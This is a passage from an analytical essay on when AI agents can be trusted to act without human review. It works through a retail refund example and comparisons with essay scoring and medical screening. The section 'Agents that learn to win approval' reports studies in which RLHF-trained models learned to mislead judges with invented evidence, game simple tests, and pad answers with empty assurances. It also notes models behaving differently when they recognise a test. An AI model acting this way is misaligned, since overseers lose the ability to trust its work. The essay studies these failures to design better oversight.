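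4. Promote the agent if the score reaches 2.77. End the trial without promotion if it falls to −1.56. Otherwise take another case.

The two limits depend on the risks the retailer accepts, here a 5% chance of promoting the 95% agent and a 20% chance of turning down the 98% agent. An agent with no disagreements qualifies after 90 cases. It needs about 30 more agreements to make up for each disagreement, and two disagreements in the first ten cases end the trial. Wald's approximate formulas give an average of about 160 cases for the 98% agent and 80 for the 95% agent, compared with 234 in the fixed trial. The true averages are somewhat higher because one disagreement can push the score well below the lower limit.

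An agent whose true rate falls between the two rates may take much longer to test, so the retailer should set a maximum number of cases. The retailer must also stop the trial when the results reach either limit. If it restarts the trial whenever the agent fails, it is again checking until the agent passes.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each new case, that allows checking to stop at any point. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) defines it as a series in which the chance that any interval misses the true value stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. An ordinary 95% interval limits that chance to 5% for a single look only. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs a confidence sequence for a single probability, as a counterpart to the Clopper–Pearson interval.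 With a confidence sequence, the retailer could check its dashboard after every case and promote the agent the first time the lower end of the interval passed the target.

The freedom to check at any time requires more cases. A simple confidence sequence that gives equal weight to all possible rates at the start needs 158 agreements in a row to show that the true rate is above 95%, while a single planned check needs 59. Wald's test is better if the retailer can specify the good and bad rates in advance, and a confidence sequence is better if managers will look at the figures whenever they like.

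### Borrowing evidence from similar categories

For rare categories, even the efficient tests may take too long. A Bayesian estimate can shorten the wait by combining the new record with earlier evidence. The retailer states its existing belief as a number of imagined past cases, then adds the real ones.

Suppose the agent has performed well on refunds for clothes, shoes and toys, and the retailer now wants to add kitchen goods. The retailer decides to count the evidence from the older categories as 100 cases with 97 agreements. The agent then matches staff on 48 of 50 kitchen refunds. The combined estimate is (97 + 48) ÷ 150, or 96.7%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 93% and 99%. Without the earlier evidence, the lower end was 86.5%.

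The gain depends on the assumption that kitchen refunds resemble the others. If the agent had agreed on only 42 of the 50, the rate for kitchen refunds alone would be 84%, but the combined estimate would still be 92.7%, hiding a real weakness. The retailer should publish the assumption with the result and show the kitchen rate beside the combined estimate. It should base the weight of the borrowed cases on how much the agent's rate has differed between past categories. If the rates have ranged from 85% to 99%, a weight of 100 cases is far too high.

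Taneja and Weber considered pooling of this kind and a Bayesian count that would not restart after a rejection. They decided against both for now to keep each category's record separate and easy to audit. Keeping records separate seems too cautious for clothes and kitchen goods, but it is right for actions as different as refunds and account closures.

Bayesian methods rest on other assumptions, which should also be stated. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses a Bayesian method to reach conclusions such as "90% confidence" that a system's accuracy is above 0.999. Its model assumes that the cases are independent and drawn from a stable pattern of use, assumptions the paper describes as approximate at best.

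### Long windows and old versions

A longer window makes the rate more precise, but the agent may change before the window is full. Suppose the retailer calculates the rate from the last 200 refunds and updated the agent partway through them. The old version handled 150 and agreed with staff on 98%. The new one handled 50 and agreed on 88%. The combined rate is 95.5%, above the threshold, although the version being considered for autonomy disagrees with staff on about one request in eight.

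Jarmak argues that a record describes one combination of model, instructions and surrounding software, and that changing any of them reopens the question. She warns against counting successful trials from before a change, since they are evidence about a system that no longer exists. Chatrath and colleagues likewise require new cases after any change to the approved arrangement.

Applying this to every small edit would keep some agents on trial forever. A change to the wording of a greeting probably has little effect on refund decisions, so the retailer could count the earlier cases at a reduced weight, as it might with cases from a similar category. If the underlying model is replaced, the retailer should start again. Where possible, it should freeze the version during the trial. If the supplier can change the model without notice, Jarmak advises recording the dates of the evaluation and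 treating later results with suspicion.

Short rolling windows work better for deciding when to restore review. Testing the results repeatedly is less of a concern there because a false alarm only leads to some extra checking. If the retailer restores review after five or more disagreements in 50 checked decisions, an agent that has fallen to 85% agreement triggers the rule in 89% of full windows. An agent still at 98% triggers it in about 0.3% of non-overlapping windows, but more often if the retailer updates the count after every case.

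For account closures, there is no good way to get a sample that is both large enough to be precise and recent enough to reflect the current agent. At 30 closures a month, a trial of 234 cases takes nearly eight months. If the retailer updates the agent every two months, each version handles about 60 closures, which can show better than 95% agreement only if there are no disagreements. An agent with a true agreement rate of 98% would have no disagreements in 60 cases about 30% of the time.

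## Whether a record under review predicts action without review

Even a precise agreement rate only describes how an agent performed while someone was checking its work. The fifth premise is that the agent will perform about as well when nobody is checking. This may not hold, because giving the agent autonomy may change which cases it gets, what people ask of it and what happens to its mistakes. Ending review also removes much of the evidence that would reveal a problem.

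### Different cases and different requests

Suppose the refund agent agrees with staff on 99% of ordinary requests and 80% of unusual ones, such as a return from abroad with customs duty to reclaim. During the trial, experienced staff took most of the unusual requests, so these made up only 5% of the agent's work and its overall agreement rate was 98%. After promotion, the agent gets every request, 20% of them unusual, and the rate falls to 95%. The disagreement rate more than doubles, although the agent is no worse at either kind of request. The retailer could have predicted the drop by weighting the two rates by the expected mix of requests, but only because the trial included some unusual ones.

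An overall score can also hide the effect of new cases. In Weber and Taneja's small, machine-graded pilot, the mean grade was still 0.930 after the move to a new topic. But the grade for actionability (whether an answer gives a clear next step) was 0.770, and the grade for staying within safe limits was 0.870, so the other four qualities must have averaged about 0.985.

People may behave differently once the agent is promoted. If customers discover that it pays small claims for damaged goods within seconds, some will send more false claims. Suppose undeserved claims rise from 1% to 4% of requests, and the agent pays half of them. Its wrongful payments rise from 5 to 20 in 1,000 requests without any change in its skill. Colleagues may also give the agent larger jobs or shorter instructions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code works for longer stretches in auto mode, which suggests that work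 without approvals can differ from work with them. A trial under review can't show how people will treat an agent that acts alone, so the retailer should promote it for a small share of customers first.

### Updates that break old successes

An update can make an agent more accurate overall and still cause it to get some decisions wrong that it used to get right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls each of these new errors a *negative flip*.

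Suppose the old version of the refund agent decides 900 of 1,000 test requests correctly. The new version gets 60 of those 900 wrong but corrects 80 of the old version's 100 mistakes, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If most of the 60 new mistakes concern baby products, the agent may no longer deserve autonomy in that category, but no one could tell that from the overall accuracy.

Losses of this size do occur. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether search results are relevant. With one set of instructions, replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. Llama 3.1 was still much better, since switching back would have lost 21.8% of the judgements it got right. Another set of instructions caused much higher losses for nearly all the model families, so instructions that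 worked well with an old model may need retesting with a new one.

Updates can also change the form of an answer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check in which one Claude model wrote JavaScript instead of Python and another wrapped its results in extra data. A reviewer would probably notice and fix this, but software that passes the agent's output straight to a payment system might fail or misread it. In the same check, a database function written by one model passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the supplier, but language models can give different answers to the same request, so one failure is weak evidence.

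### Mistakes that a reviewer used to stop

Suppose the retailer's agent prepares product listings. Each listing takes 50 steps, such as copying a weight, choosing a postage band and writing a description. The agent gets 1% of steps wrong. An employee watches it work, fixes each mistake on the spot and then approves the finished listing. The dashboard shows 100% approval if it counts only finished listings, and 99% if it counts steps.

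Without her, the mistakes stay in. If the chance of an error at each step is e and errors are independent, the share of tasks with at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, about 39% of 50-step listings (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would contain at least one error. To keep 95% of listings free of errors, the agent would need to get 99.9% of steps right. Demonstrating that accuracy at 95% confidence would take about 2,900 independent steps without a mistake.

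Independence is a strong assumption. If errors cluster in a few difficult listings, fewer than 39% will contain one. The agent may also notice a mistake and correct it. But one error can cause others. A wrong weight puts a product in the wrong postage band, and the retailer then undercharges every customer who buys it.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether models make more mistakes once they have already made some. The researchers gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best of them had made an error in more than half of its runs. The researchers then edited the conversation history to include wrong totals. The more errors they planted, the less accurate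 the models were at turn 100.

When a reviewer corrects an agent's mistakes, the agent no longer sees them in its history. Its error rate per step may therefore be lower under review than after promotion, when its mistakes remain in view. But this effect disappeared in models that reason in writing before they answer, as many current agents do. For those agents, the main danger is that mistakes remain in the work.

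In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied this second danger in 52 professional fields, from accounting to music notation. They had 19 models change a document and then reverse the change, ten times over, with no human correction. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again. A perfect editor would end with the original document, so they could measure the damage without an answer key. Each edit took place in a new session, so errors carried over only through the document.

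The table shows the average share of the content that survived, alongside a simple forecast that assumes each pair of edits removes the same proportion of the remaining content as the first pair.

| Model | After 2 edits | Forecast for 20 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

The early scores were useful for ranking the models, since the same five led after 2 edits and after 20, but they were a poor guide to how much damage to expect. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after 2 edits but were 16 points apart after 20, and the simple forecast was too pessimistic for all three. To learn how an agent will perform over 20 unreviewed steps, an organisation therefore has to let it take 20 steps in a copy of its systems where mistakes do no harm.

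These losses will not be the same size in every job. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test. It reports that Python code lost less than 1% on average and argues that finished products can limit the damage with automatic checks. Microsoft sells such products, but the argument is reasonable because a check that catches a mistake immediately does the same job as the employee who corrected the listings.

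Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's Codex software, so the drop depends on the surrounding tools as well as the model.

Some corrections never reach the record because they happen after the agent has finished. *Soei* examined 45 coding sessions by one developer and estimated that in 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code, no independent check followed the last edit. The code may still have been right, and the developer may have tested it outside the agent's software. But if he did, his testing was part of the reason the work turned out well, and letting the agent work without review would remove that testing.

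### Agents that learn to win approval

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second would rate highly. An organisation can similarly train an agent on its own reviewers' approvals. If those reviewers make predictable mistakes, the agent may learn to produce work that they accept even when it is wrong.

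Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the difference on tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. The researchers compared each model before and after training. They hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, and paid bonuses for correct verdicts. Judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and didn't know which version of the model had produced the work.

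After training, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the training feedback, and by 14.3 points on the programs. Correctness barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one kind of feedback. Training had made the answers more persuasive through selective or invented evidence. It had also made the programs harder to read and better at passing the simple tests that people tend to run.

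The models in that experiment were small, and when they were trained to write programs, they were rewarded for passing two simple tests, which stood in for human ratings. Later experiments had similar results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48% after such training, but misleading language also became more common. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small experiment on legal questions, a score that should have exposed this problem rose to about 0.99 even though almost all of the 84 test answers were wrong.

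Training on approval doesn't always make an agent worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of another model. The trained model's accuracy improved strongly at first, then fell sharply while the verdicts became more favourable. It had learned to fill its answers with empty assurances that they were correct. Using known right answers for 1% of the training questions prevented the collapse. The judge was a model rather than a person, so the same share might not work for a retailer, but the method takes little enough work to try.

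When reviewers' corrections influence an agent's later answers, as in Weber and Taneja's design, a rising approval rate can mean that the agent has become better at handling refunds or better at pleasing its reviewers. If one employee dislikes paying claims without a receipt, the agent may propose more refusals to her. The retailer should therefore reserve some cases with known answers for deciding whether to promote the agent, and never tune the agent on them. Blind review also protects against persuasive wording, but not against an agent that has learned to repeat the employee's mistakes.

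Good behaviour under review may also fail to last for reasons other than training. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### When reviewers' decisions stop arriving

Once nobody reviews refunds, the retailer has no new human decisions to compare with the agent's. A dashboard that shows the last 50 reviewed cases may keep showing 96% agreement for months, although all 50 date from before the agent's promotion.

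Worse, a lack of review can look like good performance. Weber and Taneja's system demotes an agent when its correction rate exceeds a limit, but in the autonomous tier people step in only for exceptions. If they don't see the agent's mistakes, the correction rate stays near zero. A separate trigger, for unfamiliar inputs, doesn't depend on reviewers. The AWS scheme has a similar weakness. Operators' rejections cap an agent's safety score, but in the top tier people examine actions only afterwards, so they have no proposals to reject and the cap rises.

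Complaints reveal some of the errors that go unseen without review, but they are one-sided. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may complain, but one who receives £40 too much probably won't. If the agent became steadily more generous, complaints would therefore fall even as it lost more money.

### Provisional promotion and random audits

A defender of promotion by agreement can reply that promotion need not be permanent. If the retailer can detect a problem quickly and take back the agent's autonomy, the record under review only has to justify a trial period. This is a good reply for small refunds. Its strength depends on how long the retailer takes to detect a problem and how much damage the agent can do in the meantime.

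The basic tool is a random audit, in which the retailer's software picks some of the agent's completed decisions by chance and a person judges them without seeing the agent's answer. If N is the number of decisions a day, a the share that people audit and e the error rate, then

average number of days per detected error = 1 ÷ (N × a × e)

Suppose the agent makes 200 decisions a day in the Christmas season, 2% of them are wrong, and staff audit 5% of all decisions. Staff then check ten decisions a day and find an error about once every five days. The agent makes 20 errors in that time, so the retailer misses 19 of them. These figures assume that auditors recognise every error they see.

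| Work | Decisions | Audits at 5% | Average time to find one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds at Christmas | 200 a day | 10 a day | 5 days |
| Small refunds, normal months | 1,000 a month | 50 a month | 1 month |
| Account closures | 30 a month | 1.5 a month | 33 months |

Staff check one decision in 20, so in every row the agent makes, on average, 20 errors for each one they find. Twenty mistaken refunds at £20 each cost £400. Twenty wrongful closures at £5,000 each would cost £100,000, and the retailer would have waited nearly three years to discover the first. Auditing a sample is therefore a reasonable safeguard for refunds but almost useless for closures, where the retailer would have to check every case.

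One error doesn't show that the agent has become worse, since even a good agent makes some. Suppose the retailer restores review when staff find five or more errors in the latest 50 audits. If the agent's error rate jumps to 10% at Christmas, 50 new audits take five days and have a 57% chance of triggering the rule. By then the agent has made about 100 errors. If staff audit half of all decisions, they complete 50 audits in half a day, and the agent makes about ten errors in that time. Auditing heavily makes sense for the first weeks after a promotion or an update, and staff can reduce the share later.

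Auditors may become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents and found that their approval rates rose with experience. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rates rose by an average of 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for each of three agents. The similar increases suggest that the reviewers changed, rather than any one agent, though the study had too little data to compare the same reviewers closely. The retailer can include deliberate errors in its audits to see whether staff still catch them.

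Automated auditors can be less accurate on long tasks. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Their accuracy fell from 76% to 57% when tasks ran past 16 steps, because the last few screenshots couldn't confirm what had happened earlier. Long tasks also let uncorrected errors accumulate, so a person with access to the full record should audit some of these.

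### Demotion, new tests and limits

Demotion works best when it applies to one category of task at a time. Malik's network-repair system lowers an agent's level for one type of fault when failures of that type exceed a limit, and can return the whole system to giving advice if failures rise everywhere. The retailer could likewise restore review for kitchen goods while the agent continues to handle clothes. AWS requires a score five points higher to enter a tier than to stay in it, so that small changes in score don't move an agent back and forth.

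Audited agreement may also fall because the staff have changed how they decide. If the retailer has told them to be more generous, the agent needs the new policy rather than a repair. Restoring review is still sensible while someone finds the cause, if the retailer has the staff for it. Reviewing 200 decisions a day at a minute each takes more than three hours, and a retailer that has dismissed its refund staff or let them forget the policy can't do it properly.

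Tests before each update can prevent some of these demotions. In the AWS design, any change to an agent's instructions, settings or tools triggers a run on cases with known answers, including attempts to trick the agent. A single unauthorised use of a tool in those attempts blocks the release. The system keeps the last version that passed and can restore it if a later one fails. AWS gives no results for the design. An unannounced change by the model's supplier might not trigger the tests, so the retailer should also run them on a schedule and include requests that the previous version got right, to reveal negative flips. AWS also puts test cases into live work and checks which tools the agent uses and in what order.

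Limits on spending and scope reduce the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a fault. If the agent can refund at most £5,000 a day and the retailer takes five days to notice a serious fault, it can't pay out more than £25,000 in that time. Malik's system limits which devices an agent may act on, how often it may do so and how many devices it may change at once.

The retailer could test the fifth premise directly by randomly sending half of the eligible refunds through the usual approval and letting the agent decide the rest alone. Staff would then judge a sample from each half without knowing which was which. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 5% would require about 590 judgements per half. In the reviewed half, staff should judge the agent's original proposals rather than the corrected versions, so that the test compares the agent's own decisions. The test would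 still miss some changes in customers' behaviour, since people who discover a weakness in the agent can exploit it in both halves.

### Harm that an audit cannot undo

An audit happens after the action, so it can stop the agent from repeating a mistake, but it can't recover money from a fraudster who has disappeared or make leaked customer data private again. An audit of a 5% sample also has only a one-in-twenty chance of including any particular disastrous action.

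An organisation can make some actions reversible by preparing in advance. Malik's system saves a device's settings before each change and restores them automatically if a later health check fails. The retailer could hold refunds overnight and audit them before the money leaves, although a one-day hold gives little protection when staff need five days to find an error. If the retailer could not reverse an action even with a saved copy or a delay, someone must approve it beforehand, however good the agent's record.

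## How essay scoring, eye screening and breast screening judged machines

Three older fields had to decide when a machine could take over a human judgement, and each chose a different standard. Exam bodies compared essay-scoring software with human markers. The developers of an eye-screening system compared it with experts who had better images than the clinic did. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI, then counted the cancers diagnosed afterwards.

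### Essay scoring and human markers

Essay-scoring software usually learns from essays that people have already marked. In 2012 Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out guidelines that testing programmes still use. All three worked at Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school. They asked for five kinds of evidence:

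- the software suits the purpose of the test
- its scores agree with human scores
- its scores are related to independent measures, such as marks in writing courses
- it works across different tasks and versions of the test
- its consequences are acceptable for test-takers as a whole and for subgroups

Agreement is only one of the five, and Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for software that complements human marking in high-stakes tests. But agreement is the easiest to express as a pass mark. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list three thresholds from the framework that became common practice:

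- **Weighted kappa of at least 0.70.** Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. This version penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss.
- **A drop of less than 0.10.** The weighted kappa between software and human may be only slightly lower than the one between two humans.
- **A standardised mean difference under 0.15.** This is the gap between the average machine score and the average human score, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

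The threshold is 0.70 because, at that correlation, the software's scores account for about half of the variation in human scores (0.7² = 0.49). Like the 95% in many promotion schemes, it isn't based on how much harm a wrong score would do.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how Texas applied these rules to nearly 9.7 million written answers from its reading and writing tests. Software alone scored about 72% of them. People scored the rest without seeing the software's score, and the human score counted. Those answers included a random sample of about 10%, plus answers that looked unusual or on which the software had low confidence. The software did poorly on the low-confidence answers, so these were the cases where human scorers were most needed.

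On short answers in the random sample, the software matched the human score 87.1% of the time on average, while two humans matched each other 84.8% of the time. Exact matches were rarer on essays. For the ideas in one fourth-grade essay, marked from 0 to 6, the software gave the same score as the human only 49.3% of the time. Its weighted kappa was still 0.87, because most misses were by one point. A retailer could use weighted kappa for refund amounts, where £19 instead of £20 hardly matters. It would add nothing for account closures, because an account is either open or closed.

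The comparison with human agreement is fair only if human agreement is measured accurately. One set of Texas data consisted mostly of answers on which two markers had already agreed, which made human agreement look much higher than it was. The analysts noticed and used a fuller sample. A retailer that measured agreement between its employees only on cases where they had already agreed would also overestimate it, and might reject a good agent as a result.

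The comparison also becomes more lenient as the human markers become less consistent. On one Texas short-answer question, two humans had a weighted kappa of only 0.68, so the software could have passed with anything above 0.58. (It reached 0.74.)

### What agreement missed in essays

Les Perelman, a retired professor at MIT, showed in 2014 that essay-scoring software could agree closely with human markers and still reward nonsense. His BABEL Generator produces grammatical but meaningless essays. Engadget (2014) quotes a typical sentence: "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." According to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*, one such essay scored 5.4 out of 6 on a writing tutorial that used the same scoring technology as a business-school admissions test. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* reports consistently high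 scores on several other systems, including ETS's e-rater.

E-rater measures features such as vocabulary, grammatical errors and organisation. In ordinary essays these features tend to accompany good writing, so ETS could report that e-rater agreed with a human marker on some tasks more closely than two humans agreed with each other. Hardly any ordinary essays have the features without the quality, so a comparison on ordinary essays can't show what happens when someone writes one that does. The retailer's refund agent might likewise match staff on honest requests because these tend to include a photo and a polite explanation, which a fraudster can also supply.

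ETS researchers responded with a detector for BABEL essays, described in *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023), and the three hold a patent on it. Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that this solves a problem that doesn't exist. He built the generator to show that students could put the right features into any essay, however incoherent, and a filter for one program's output doesn't stop them. He is right about the filter, but his experiment doesn't show how often real students succeed with such tricks, and in the GRE a human also scores each essay.

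Overall agreement can also hide unfairness to particular groups. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found notable gaps between average e-rater and human scores for certain demographic groups on the GRE. Such gaps can cancel out in the overall average. If software marks a tenth of test-takers half a point too low and everyone else about 0.06 of a point too high, its overall average still matches the human average.

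Casabianca and colleagues examine another weakness, which is that the usual measures treat one person's mark as the right answer. They consider a measure based on the essay's *true score*, the average mark it would get from a very large number of markers:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of the machine's scores against true scores ÷ variance of true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means that the software predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every essay the average mark. Analysts can estimate PRMSE if at least some essays have two human marks, because the differences between those marks show how much random error a single mark contains. On one question, two humans' marks had a correlation of 0.82, while the software's correlation with the true score was 0.99, so the software predicted the average mark that markers would give better than any single marker did. On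 another question, the software would have passed the usual thresholds, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in means, but its PRMSE was only 0.25.

Like a majority vote, a true score of this kind evens out random slips but keeps any mistakes that the markers share.

In Texas, the argument has moved from researchers to school districts, because scores affect schools' official ratings. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that more than a third of the exams Dallas submitted for human rescoring came back with higher marks. The Austin Chronicle reports that rescoring raised the results of 38 schools in Arlington, some by a whole letter grade. These increases are weaker evidence against the software than they seem, because the districts chose which exams to submit, and presumably chose those whose scores seemed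 too low. Human markers also disagree with each other. In the state's random sample, two human markers gave an essay different marks for its ideas 31% to 40% of the time, so human rescoring would have changed many scores even if a human had marked the exams first. A fair test would rescore a random sample of each district's exams.

### Eye screening and the expert reading centre

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. The company IDx developed a system for use in ordinary doctors' offices that analyses photographs of the retina and decides, without a human reading them, whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

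*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested an eye-screening system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care offices. The researchers compared its results with a specialist reading centre's assessment of separate, better images, rather than with local doctors' judgments. Certified photographers took these images, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the system's images and showed it in three dimensions. At the centre, in Wisconsin, three experienced readers graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the system's results. The centre also examined scans of the retina's thickness.

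Primary care doctors may not feel able to judge a retina, and even eye specialists miss many cases of disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of the cases that the same grading standard identified. Of the 819 people whose results the researchers could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild disease. A doctor who found 33% of them would have caught about 65 and missed the other 133. If that doctor's opinion had been the standard, a perfect system would have appeared to raise 133 false alarms. Even if the doctor never misjudged a healthy eye, the system would have cleared only 82.4% of the patients the doctor called healthy, just under the trial's target of 82.5%.

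The trial set separate requirements for *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the system clears.

| | Minimum in the formal test | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

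Both results were above the targets, but the true sensitivity could still be below 85%. The measured figure was 87.2%, with an interval extending down to 81.8%, and the formal test showed only that sensitivity was above 75%. An organisation that treats 87.2% as proof of at least 85% makes the same error as a retailer that promotes an agent because it agreed with reviewers in 48 of 50 cases.

In other ways the trial was much stricter than a typical promotion scheme. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient and kept IDx away from it until the end. Nobody analysed the results early. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the trial would include enough cases of disease, and adjusted the specificity figure to allow for this. They also calculated a worst case by assuming that the system was wrong about 40 people who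 lacked a complete expert grading. In that case, sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, both still above the formal minimums.

A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues give several reasons for the fall to 87%. In the laboratory, the experts judged the same flat images as the software, so they couldn't count it as wrong for missing disease that those images didn't show. The clinic's photographers also had only four hours of training, and the trial recruited new patients instead of using an existing set of images.

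The system checks for only one condition. It failed to flag 6 of the 11 people with a sign that can indicate glaucoma, and 13 of the 26 with signs that can indicate another eye disease. The trial did not count these misses as errors, but an eye specialist might have noticed the signs.

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system in April 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. IDx funded the trial and is listed among the authors' affiliations, although the regulator had a say in the design. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that, by the manufacturer's count, more than 1,000 clinics have since adopted the system. The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability for the system's mistakes in place of the clinician.

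Later systems have faced similar tests. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new preregistered study that the company ran at eight sites when it developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three studies of a rival system with more than 1,200 patients, again judged against a reading centre. But *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that such a system gets no continual feedback once it is in use and no clinician reads the images.

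### Breast screening and cancers found later

Expert readers and the machine can miss the same cancer. Breast screening can reveal some of these shared mistakes, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last scheduled one. Some interval cancers grow only after the screening, so nobody could have detected them then. Comparing the number of interval cancers in two randomly assigned groups of women is therefore more useful than a raw count.

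The Swedish MASAI trial made that comparison. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial compared radiologists with and without AI and provides no direct evidence about screening by AI alone.

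The first results concerned workload and detection. According to ICT&amp;health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), a 2023 analysis found that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, and a later one found 29% more cancers detected at screening. Neither figure showed whether the AI group was missing dangerous cancers.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published that evidence in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their analysis covers 105,915 women who joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022.

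| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, and the upper end of the interval was just below that limit of 1.20, so the result rules out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. It doesn't establish a fall of 12%, despite AusDoc's headline, because the interval also includes a rise of up to 18%.

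The margin allowed interval cancers to rise by 20% over the standard rate, or about one more for every 2,800 women screened. The trial's designers were willing to risk this for less reading work and possibly better detection.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from radiologists finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with 262 and 93 in the standard group. Sensitivity is the share of these cancers found at screening, so finding more there raises it even if the number of interval cancers barely changes. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing and would never have harmed the women. Most were probably worth finding, but the trial would need longer follow-up to show how many.

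Measuring outcomes is also slow and expensive. The trial needed more than 100,000 women to observe about 175 interval cancers, and the main result came more than three years after the last woman joined. A company that updates its agent every two months would have replaced the tested version long before it had a result.

### What the three standards revealed

| | Essay scoring | Eye screening | Breast screening |
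|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Human markers' scores | Grades from experts with better images | Cancers diagnosed after screening |
| Typical requirement | Weighted kappa of 0.70 and close to human agreement | Sensitivity above 75%, specificity above 77.5% | Less than a 20% rise in interval cancers |
| Errors it can expose | Departures from the markers | Errors that ordinary doctors share | Errors that all readers share, if the cancer appears |
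| Errors it can miss | Any that markers share | Any that the experts share, and other diseases | Unnecessary detection, and harm that takes years to appear |
| Human role afterwards | In Texas, people score about 28% of answers | No human reads the images | At least one radiologist reads every image |

Of the three fields, breast screening has the most direct evidence about harm, yet it gives its software the least autonomy. This is partly because of what each machine replaced. In Sweden, two specialists were already reading every mammogram, so removing both would have meant giving up a good service. Many people with diabetes were having no eye examination, so a system that missed one case in eight could still find disease that would otherwise have gone unseen. In Texas, the alternative to scoring essays by machine was to pay for more human markers. The Austin Chronicle reports that the state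 saved about $9.8 million by hiring nearly 10,000 fewer of them.

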